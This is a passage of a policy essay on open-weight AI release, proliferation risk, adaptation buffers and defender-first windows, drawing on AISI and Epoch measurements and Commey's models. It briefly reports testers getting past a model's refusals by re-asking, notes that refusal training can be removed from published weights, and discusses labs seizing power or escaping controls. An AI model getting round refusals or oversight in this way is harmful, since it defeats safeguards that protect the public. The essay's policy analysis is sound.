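Defenders must also divide their effort among many kinds of attack. A country might prepare well for one pandemic and be overwhelmed by two at once, or protect itself against viruses and neglect swarms of small drones. Attackers can choose the kind of attack that defenders have prepared for least. But defenders do best where one measure covers many threats and doesn't rely on thousands of separate organizations to act. Good ventilation, for example, works against many viruses, and a software company can automatically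 send one fix to millions of machines.

Restricting models can leave defenders worse off. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to investigate with a commercial frontier model after OpenAI's test models hacked it. The provider's safeguards blocked Hugging Face, so it turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A restrictive policy that blocks victims along with attackers is a bad one. The provider could have avoided the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted service, but such arrangements have to be in place before an emergency.

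### A release that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall published weights, as Amodei said in his July statement (reported in Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*). A developer that mistakenly publishes a dangerous model can therefore never correct the error, whereas one that mistakenly withholds a harmless model can publish it a month later and lose only that month's benefits.

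Developers also learn more about what a model can do after its release. Tests before release measure what it can do with the testers' tools and techniques. Over the following year, people who hold the weights may retrain the model on specialized data, connect it to better software or let it work on a problem for much longer. If someone discovers that a hosted model can help design a pathogen, the provider can change the service that day. Once the weights have been published, announcing such a discovery mainly alerts malicious holders that their copies have this ability.

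Waiting has value even for a developer who thinks publication is probably safe, but how much depends on what other developers do. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, withholding delays public access to the capability by four months. That could be enough time to repair important software, but it's a much smaller benefit than keeping the capability out of circulation permanently.

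Waiting to release a model can also have irreversible effects. A company that keeps its best model private might use it to gain lasting power over everyone else, as the coup scenarios suggest. Nobody can take back a release, but that doesn't prove that withholding is always the cautious choice. The irreversibility of release is a strong reason for caution when the main danger is misuse, and a weaker one when it is the developer.

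The number of holders also affects who decides whether to publish the weights. If ten companies have comparable models and nine decide that publication is too risky, the tenth can still publish and so decide for all of them. That company is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate of the risk, and its estimate may be low because it has overlooked something. Each new holder that can publish adds another chance of such a mistake.

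### A regulated middle

Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, applied several of these worries to Zuckerberg's balance of power. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, was responding to a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by Zuckerberg. His reply appeared on July 31, ten days before Meta's longer essay.

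In a text republished by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, Wroe compares the pluralist case to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good people outshoot the bad. He allows that AI is much more than a weapon. The comparison is least apt for software defense, because a gun doesn't make people less vulnerable to attack, while an AI that repairs a widely used program can protect people who have never heard of it. It fits much better when an attack is fast and targets the human body.

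Wroe's main objection is that nobody has shown that the balance would be stable. Cold War strategists spent whole careers trying to work out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, and Wroe sees little hope of doing the same for billions of players with superintelligence. Zuckerberg could answer that most of those billions would never want to attack anyone, which makes the situation unlike a nuclear standoff. But the few who did would be hard to identify, and some might not care about retaliation, so the methods that restrained the two superpowers would be of limited use against them.

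Even if a stable balance exists, Wroe thinks the period before the world reaches it could bring enough damage from cyberattacks and other threats to derail the better future permanently. This seems to me his strongest argument, because Zuckerberg is most confident about cybersecurity in the long run, after superintelligence has secured most of the world's code, and criminals could download a capable model before then.

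Wroe also argues that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between open distribution and concentration in a government and one or two labs. He favors a third option, in which accountable, elected governments regulate access and developers deploy models cautiously enough for defenders to keep pace. He wants wide and equitable distribution eventually. He describes China as encouraging the open release of powerful models with little regard for safety, but he would rather negotiate mutual restraint with it than race.

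This third option is attractive but incomplete. Wroe wants countries outside the United States and China to have a say, but the American government is the elected government with authority over most frontier developers. Export controls took Fable and Mythos offline for weeks, and a hospital or bank in another country might risk a similar loss of access by relying on that government's judgment. Regulated access would appeal much more to such countries if they had contractual guarantees or held some copies themselves under agreed security rules.

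He is less convincing when he treats Zuckerberg's separate approach to biology as evidence that the strategy can't be reliable for cyberattacks, since biology and software could differ in how easy defense is. But making an exception for biology is a practical problem, because a developer publishes a general model as one file. A government can control dangerous biological materials without restricting software, but anyone who downloads the model for cybersecurity also gets the biology, unless the developer has kept dangerous biological knowledge out and people can't easily train it back in.

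### What Anthropic proposes

Some people concluded from Anthropic's refusal to sign the industry letter that the company wanted to ban open weights. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*, critics accused the company of disguising its commercial interests as concern for safety. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting a ban.

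Some US officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Besides seeing benefits in harmless open models, Amodei thinks such a ban would do little to prevent the outcomes he fears most. These include domination by an authoritarian state and, as Mint summarizes his view, the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Stopping an insurance company in Ohio from using Kimi K3, for example, wouldn't take the weights away from a terrorist or slow down a secret military project.

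Besides mandatory safety tests, Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments and stopping industrial-scale distillation. Both would make it harder for new developers to reach the frontier. Mint notes that Anthropic had accused Alibaba, in a letter to a US Senate committee, of the largest known distillation attack on Claude. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

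Even without a ban, the testing requirement could substantially affect open weights. Suppose a model fails because it gives substantial help with biological weapons. A company that offers it through a hosted service might pass a second test after adding filters and monitoring accounts. A company that wants to publish the weights can't rely on those protections, because holders can remove them. If developers may not release models that fail, applying the same rules to open and closed models could still stop many more open releases than closed ones.

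That would be justified if the extra risk were real, and Amodei expects it to be especially serious in biology. He worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated Covid vaccines. But he objects only to publishing dangerous capabilities, and wants the tests to show which models have them.

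### Controlling chips, weights and use

*Superintelligence Strategy* provides a fuller plan for limiting the spread of dangerous AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They warn that the spread of AI with expert skills in hacking and virology would lower the barriers for people who want to cause a catastrophe. They think that whether a technology with both civilian and destructive uses should spread widely depends on whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

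"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a nonproliferation plan with three parts. Compute security means controlling who gets advanced AI chips, for instance by tracking sales and checking that the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Information security means protecting model weights and sensitive research from theft. AI security means building safeguards that stop people from misusing a model and keep the model itself under control.

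Export controls on chips, protection of weights against theft, and training models to refuse dangerous requests each cover a weakness in the others. Export controls do little if a hostile group can steal a finished model and run it on rented machines. Protection against theft doesn't help if a customer can get instructions for a weapon by asking the hosted model. A model that reliably refuses such requests is safe only as long as nobody obtains the weights and trains the refusals away. A developer that publishes the weights gives up protection against theft and much of the benefit of refusal training. Limits on chips are then the main remaining barrier, and they become less effective as smaller models improve.

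Hendrycks and colleagues support strict nonproliferation but oppose letting a single project monopolize superintelligence, because they expect rival states to treat an attempt at monopoly as a threat and sabotage it. Their plan tries to keep the most dangerous systems from terrorists and reckless individuals while accepting that several states will have them.

### Who restrains the few?

The strongest objection to keeping the number of holders small is that those holders might themselves be the danger. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that frontier labs with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. It adds that the labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and that there is no productive and predictable balance between AI companies and the US government. Open weights wouldn't necessarily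 create that balance, but its absence is much more serious when only a few organizations hold frontier models.

Keeping the number of holders small means relying on those holders to guard the weights and behave well, often with little public evidence that they do. The industry letter, in a passage Willison quotes, points out that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

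Some people accept a great deal of concentration because they think survival requires it. They reason that if AI leads to cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, a government must prevent anyone from building them. Threatening retaliation won't be enough once thousands of groups could attack, since some of them will be suicidal, irrational or mistaken about what others intend. A government can enforce a ban only if it is stronger than the groups it polices. On this view, the United States and China would end up controlling the most powerful AI and preventing everyone else from building it.

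Defenders of this position concede that the rest of humanity would live at the mercy of whoever controlled those two governments. They hope life would be good anyway, because advanced AI could make food, housing and medicine so cheap that a ruler who cared even slightly about other people's welfare would provide for everyone. But they also concede that, even if this happened, rulers could make their own values permanent and end moral progress.

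I don't find it very reassuring that whoever held a permanent monopoly on superintelligence could easily provide for people's welfare. Rulers have often withheld food they could easily have supplied, because hunger weakened their opponents. A ruler's slight preference for people's welfare won't protect them if the ruler has a stronger preference for obedience. Under ordinary governments, people who lose their comforts can strike, vote or emigrate, but these may not work under such a monopoly.

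More people can share control of a model without more copies of it being made. A country could keep its most powerful model in one heavily guarded data center and still require a legislature, a court and an independent inspector to agree before anyone used it for certain purposes. The legislature might also set the model's priorities, and developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, even from the country's leader.

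Government oversight is easier in some ways when few organizations hold the weights. A government can place inspectors in five companies, but it can't monitor everyone who has downloaded a model. The inspectors still need expertise, access to internal models and legal protection if they report something embarrassing. They also need to start early, because the leaders of the first project to build superintelligence may be able to escape any controls introduced after the system works.

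Politics may not favor such careful arrangements. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes a conflict between security officials, who believe widely available superintelligence would empower the state's enemies, and people who find the likely government response almost as alarming. He sees the first signs of it in American officials' interest in restricting open models, the limits on frontier access to selected partners, and the shift of control over AI policy toward intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency may be good at keeping weights secret from foreign spies, but it can easily become secretive toward courts and voters too.

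Restrictions with a fixed end date would reduce this danger. If a government had to publish its reasons for withholding a capability and win a new vote to extend the restriction, it would find it harder to use a temporary emergency to justify permanent control. Defenders would also know how long they had to prepare.

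## Letting capability spread only after defenders have had time

Some people accept temporary restrictions on frontier models but think permanent ones will fail, because they expect any dangerous capability to reach many parties within a few years, whatever governments do. They think the number of holders should grow, but slowly enough that defenders are ready for each new capability by the time it is widely available.

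Efforts to manage AI's dangers have mostly focused on influencing which systems developers build and who can get them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that this approach becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They recommend also working on adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records loses less in a ransomware attack, however many gangs have the model that planned it.

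### Why restrictions get harder to maintain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for restricting AI. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that society isn't ready to stop them. But she doesn't think governments must therefore keep such models from spreading indefinitely.

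Her argument depends on two cost trends. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. If training a model with some dangerous skill costs $500 million today and that cost falls by two-thirds every year, it will be about $19 million after three years, which thousands of companies could afford. After five years it will be about $2 million.

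Toner therefore distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can track who is training the most advanced systems by watching a small number of enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to watch more people every year, because the skill required stays the same while models that have it get cheaper. She thinks chip export controls are much more realistic for the first purpose than for the second, since they can't stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement.

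Nuclear weapons are a misleading precedent for this reason. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. This regime was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors would have started with large stockpiles and enrichment plants and ended up investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would have become both more intrusive and less effective.

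### The adaptation buffer

Toner concedes that the danger would remain even if restrictions failed. She proposes using the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For cybersecurity, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease, and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She presents these as sketches by a non-expert. Several of these measures, like many of Buterin's defenses, don't need AI.

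One way to lengthen the buffer is to postpone wide availability, and Toner approves of developers keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is to see the capability coming earlier. Some AI companies run uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. If a trial gives a year's warning, defenders can use that year to prepare before the dangerous model exists. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its own models as on the cusp of doing so.

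Toner raises several of the main objections herself. If AI progresses very fast, society might face several new threats within a few years, along with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, and she is pessimistic about how it would cope. Infrastructure operators may find it extremely difficult to change their practices. A buffer can also end without warning if somebody discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, since everyone who holds those models could use it.

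Attackers' speed is a problem even when AI progress is steady. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the objection that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. The buffer helps only if the hospital starts early enough to make up for its slower pace. It probably won't without money or a legal obligation, because its managers have patients to treat now and the attack is hypothetical.

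A deeper objection is that some attacks may have no adequate defense. In Bostrom's thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, a five-year delay would postpone the disaster by about five years. Toner's strategy assumes that society can become resilient enough in the time available, which may be true of only some threats. Where it is false, her argument that permanent restrictions don't work rules out one remedy without supplying another.

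She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have long adapted to tools that help criminals but have never had to control machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation are actually worried about takeover and expect progress to be so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. Their practical proposals, such as delaying open releases by a year or two, are close to hers.

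### How long the buffer is

One rough measure of the buffer is the age of the closed models that the best open models can match. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch found the latest date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day.

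"Not significantly better" is an easy standard for open models to meet. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the best estimate of the open model's score had to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag would be six months. Epoch also says it may be understating the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

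The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate. Epoch's previous estimate of the average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag hasn't been shrinking steadily on this measure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Internal tests had put the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used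 external data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

The July study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, and eight would normally need someone with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

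In the second kind of test, the model had to attack a simulated network by itself from beginning to end. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking.

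The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help a lot if a run fails by bad luck, but very little if the model lacks a skill the next step requires. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The prices are approximate because AISI used list prices from the open models' developers but ran those models through other providers.

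AISI notes that its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. It tested fewer networks than short tasks, so it regards the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The results don't apply to biology or any other field.

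DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks during the tests, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering software, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

### Later readings

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had observed. The open models in the July study had caught up with closed models from before those advances. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether later open models will make similar advances.

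Tests of individual models after that jump show a wide gap between open and closed ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together on 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

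Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* combined scores from a range of hacking benchmarks in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3, the new open leader, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built furniture. AISI's estimate of four to seven months came from different tests, so Epoch's range of six to seven months doesn't show that open models are falling further behind. Together, the measurements suggest a buffer of roughly half a year and make one of several years look unlikely.

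A lag in months can also conceal how far ahead the current leader is. The data page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could say how long an open model would take to get there. The measured lag is only the length of the last buffer, so defenders preparing for an open model at Fable's level have to guess how long they have.

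The buffer also ends at different times for different groups. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which rules out most individuals. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less. The number of people who can run a model of a given ability therefore grows in stages. A power company may have six months before a serious criminal group can run such a model on its own machines, and perhaps a year before a teenager can.

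### Who is delayed?

Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders more, which an average lag can't show. Both groups look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. A spy agency may steal one, distill one or buy access through a front company, but a technician at a small water utility has none of these options. A restriction could therefore delay defenders of the water supply more than attackers.

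Commey's mathematical model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organized criminals, can find substitutes when a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic adversaries can't or won't, and become numerous only when an AI model is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organizations and software maintainers who could use one for protection.

Commey assigns sophisticated adversaries and defenders each a rate of finding an adequate substitute. A group with a rate of *s* per year has the same chance each week, roughly *s*/52, of finding one if it hasn't already, and its average wait is 1/*s* years. If a group has several independent routes, such as theft and distillation, their rates add up. In Commey's baseline, the adversaries' rate is 0.95, so they wait about one year on average, and the defenders' rate *d* is 0.70, so they wait about 1.4 years.

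He then calculates how much time each group can expect to spend with the capability. Later years count for less, at a discount rate *r*. For the adversaries, the total is:

*s* / (*r*(*s* + *r*))

The defenders' total is the same expression with *d* in place of *s*. The expression increases with the rate, so under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. At the baseline, where *r* is 0.35, the adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and the defenders 1.90. If the developer had published the model on the first day and both groups could use it immediately, each would have had the maximum of 2.86.

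This result compares attackers with defenders, so it doesn't show that publication is safer. Publication also gives both groups more of the capability. After *t* years of restriction, the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−*st*), and in that case publication would have given them the capability. At the baseline rates, publishing instead of withholding raises the adversaries' chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

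Publication raises the opportunists' chance the most, by nearly 100 points, because hardly any of them would have found a substitute. To decide whether to publish, a developer would need to know how much protection the defenders' 50-point gain provides, and how much harm results from the adversaries' 39 points and the opportunists' nearly 100. Commey adds a separate penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

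His own counterexamples show how easily the comparison can change. If defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries slowly (0.2), publication adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'. Publication can also add more to adversaries' capability when they find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is more useful for attack. With rates of 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders, and a model five times as useful to adversaries, the increments after a year are about 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

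The biggest weakness in this part of the argument is the assumption that attackers and defenders search independently for a substitute for a closed model. In 2026, the most obvious way to get one is to wait for a rival to publish it. When Moonshot released K3's weights, both groups could download them on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model excludes events like this that affect both groups at once. Where most people get their substitutes from public releases, the groups differ much less in when they can download a model than in how quickly they can put it to use.

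### Can defenders finish in time?

In a defender-first window, the developer gives its model to selected defenders, keeps it from everyone else for a fixed period, and then publishes the weights. Researchers who find security flaws in software already do something similar. They usually tell the manufacturer privately and announce the flaw later, so that the manufacturer has time to write a fix.

The window succeeds, in Commey's sense, if the defenders have protection working before the adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Having the model doesn't count as protection. Suppose defenders finish deployment at a rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at a rate *s*, and the window lasts *t* years. The probability of success is:

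*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The probability density for the defenders finishing at time *u* is *m*e^(−*mu*), and the chance that the adversaries have not finished by then is e^(−*su*). Integrating the product of these two from *u* = 0 to *u* = *t* gives the formula.

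In Commey's example, defenders have a one-year window, but they take two years on average to deploy (*m* = 0.5), and adversaries need only three months on average to find a substitute (*s* = 4). The window succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because the success rate would still be about 11 percent (0.5/4.5). The table's first row is his example, and the other rows apply his formula to different combinations of his rates.

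| Average time to deploy protection | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Length of window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 12.6 months | 1 year | 26% |
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 1 year | 38% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 4 months | 50% |

Against the fastest adversaries in the table, defenders raise their chance from 11 to 38 percent by deploying in about five months instead of two years. No extension of the window could raise it that much. A government that wants windows to work might therefore do more good by paying for engineers to install fixes than by asking developers to wait longer.

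Waiting can still help. With fast defenders and slow adversaries, shortening the window from a year to four months lowers the chance of success from 70 to 50 percent. Four months is the low end of the measured lag, so a rival's open release could easily cut a year-long window to about that length, regardless of what the window's organizers had promised.

The formula describes a single representative deployment. It doesn't show what fraction of the country's hospitals are safe, and it leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients who leak the model. These omissions matter when deciding how many defenders should get early access. Giving early copies to 500 organizations protects more systems than giving them to five, but it also creates 500 places where the weights could be stolen. Giving the organizations hosted access instead would reduce that risk.

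Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. Early access to a stronger model helps defenders find flaws sooner, but once a fix is public, they have to install it before anyone with a much weaker model works out what it repairs.

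### Four ways to release a model

Commey also compares the overall effects of four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He scores each by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the expected harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. In his scoring, harm grows more than proportionally with the attackers' lead, so one large gap in capability is worse than several small ones.

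He assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove safeguards from published weights. The safeguards can still be worthwhile because they deter casual criminals who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Under his baseline assumptions, they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less effective for defenders.

With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window does slightly better than safeguarded open weights and much better than the other two options. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because he capped the length at two years. A window that long is also several times the lag Epoch and AISI measured, so open rivals would probably catch up with a developer that chose it long before it ended.

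Commey tested how much the results depend on the baseline by varying thirteen inputs at once and calculating the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations. He then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

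Commey chose illustrative inputs to show how the different effects compete and didn't estimate them from data, so these shares don't give the probability that a policy is best for any real model. A share of 43.6 percent means only that safeguarded open weights scored highest in that fraction of the combinations he tried.

The results depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of the combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 percent when they are wide, almost the same as the 33.4 percent for safeguarded open weights. Someone who thinks extreme values are plausible, such as a very high rate of opportunistic misuse, will therefore find much more support for restriction. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its margin over the next policy is negligible.

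Opportunistic misuse has the clearest effect on how often controlled access wins. Controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the time in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes matters less. Controlled access wins 25.3 percent of the time when they are slowest and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. In this model, the number of less capable people who would use the capability to cause harm matters at least as much as whether China or organized crime would get it anyway, which people often ask when they argue about open weights.

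Safeguarded open weights do best when wide participation makes defense much more productive. Their share rises from 26.8 to 60.4 percent across the range Commey tried. He calls the spread of participation "reach" and sets it at 0.18 under controlled access, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 1.00 after publication. Additional defenders help because they cover different programs, languages and countries, so a thousand copies of the same security team wouldn't have the same effect.

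However, reach is not the number of holders, and the model has no variable for that number. It treats opportunistic misuse as a single amount of harm that appears when the developer publishes the weights, so it can compare closed weights with open ones, but not five holders with fifty. It also takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input, so a reader who fears that one attack could kill a billion people would have to enter a cost that reflects this before trusting any of the rankings.

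Nobody has yet measured the quantities needed to decide when a capability should spread, including how long criminals take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who could act only because a model was public. AISI's lag of four to seven months doesn't measure any of these, because it compares release dates. A criminal group might steal a model on the first day or take a year to learn to use one that it could have downloaded.

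### Who sets the pace?

The number of holders will grow gradually only if somebody controls the pace, and at present each developer sets its own. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

Neither closed nor open developers have the right incentives. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns money by restricting the weights whether or not defenders use the delay, so it may prefer to wait too long before releasing them. A company that publishes weights may win users and weaken its competitors while the harm from misuse falls on strangers, so it may publish too early.

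Commey suggests tying the end of a window to what defenders have accomplished. A developer could promise to publish once certain fixes work, certain critical systems have them, and small organizations have had help installing them, rather than on a fixed date such as June 1. This would prevent a developer from calling its private access a head start when nobody had used it to protect anything. But it would also give the developer an excuse to wait indefinitely, since some hospital will always be behind. A deadline that only an outside body could extend would help with that.

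Some open developers have begun to accept that they should apply a stricter standard than closed ones. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. The framework recommends that dangerous capabilities trigger precautions earlier when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the developer will lose most of its controls on release. It also includes society's resilience as one of four factors in judging the risk. A developer that followed this advice might publish a model in 2028 that it would have withheld in 2026, because hospitals and software companies had strengthened their defenses in the meantime. Defenders could rely on the guidance only if it bound Z.AI's competitors too.

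Even a perfectly managed delay would not address the pluralist worry that a few companies could stay ahead of everyone else indefinitely. Each new frontier model starts another delay, so by the time the public can download one model, a few companies already have the next. Any given capability spreads to more holders over the years, but the number of holders at the frontier may not grow. If a six-month lead is enough to break into a rival's computers or plan a coup, the companies at the frontier always have enough time to do it. They, or the government that regulates them, also decide who counts as a defender, so a dissident group or a hospital in a country on bad terms with Washington might have to wait until the weights are public.

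## When risk falls as the number of holders rises

Unlike Commey's model, a much simpler formula includes the number of holders as a variable, and it shows what must be true about defense for the pluralists' argument to hold.

### The 1/*n* condition

Suppose *n* parties hold a frontier model. Over some period, each has a chance *a* of attempting a catastrophic attack, and each attempt has a chance *s*(*n*) of succeeding. This second chance depends on *n* because more holders may produce better defenses. The expected number of successful attacks is:

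*n* × *a* × *s*(*n*)

Adding one more holder lowers this number only if (*n* + 1) × *s*(*n* + 1) is less than *n* × *s*(*n*), or in other words if:

*s*(*n* + 1) / *s*(*n*) < *n* / (*n* + 1)

For risk to fall as the number of holders *n* rises, the chance that an attempt succeeds has to fall faster than 1/*n*. Going from five holders to ten doubles the expected number of attempts, so the extra defense has to more than halve each attempt's chance of success. Going from ten to a hundred requires cutting that chance by more than nine-tenths.

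The condition does not depend on *a*, the chance of an attempt. If newcomers are about as likely to attack as existing holders, adding them moves the risk in the same direction whether one holder in fifty is malicious or one in a million. The good intentions of most holders are a reason to think the risk is small, but not that it falls as holders multiply.

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a potentially catastrophic technology spread widely only if it favors defense. For wider spread to reduce the expected number of successful attacks, each attempt's chance of success must fall by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises. Suppose that each holder makes one attempt, and that going from five holders to ten lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. Each attack is less likely to succeed, but the expected number of successful attacks still rises by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3.

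The risk of catastrophe includes domination as well as misuse. Let *d* be the chance that a single holder would use its monopoly to dominate everyone else, and suppose this chance falls to *d*/*n* when there are *n* holders. This is a crude model of rivals restraining one another, and it is generous to pluralists when *n* is large.

### Two illustrative examples

The table uses illustrative values, not estimates, of *a* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.2. In one example, extra holders don't improve defense, so *s* stays at 0.5. In the other, *s* = 0.5 × e^(−0.1*n*), so each new holder cuts an attempt's chance of success by about 9.5 percent. Misuse risk is the chance of at least one successful attack. If holders act independently, it equals 1 − (1 − *a* × *s*)^*n*, which is close to the expected number of successful attacks when that number is small.

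| Holders | Domination risk | Misuse risk, *s* fixed | Total risk, *s* fixed | Misuse risk, *s* falling | Total risk, *s* falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | 21% | 0.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 4% | 4.9% | 9% | 3.0% | 7% |
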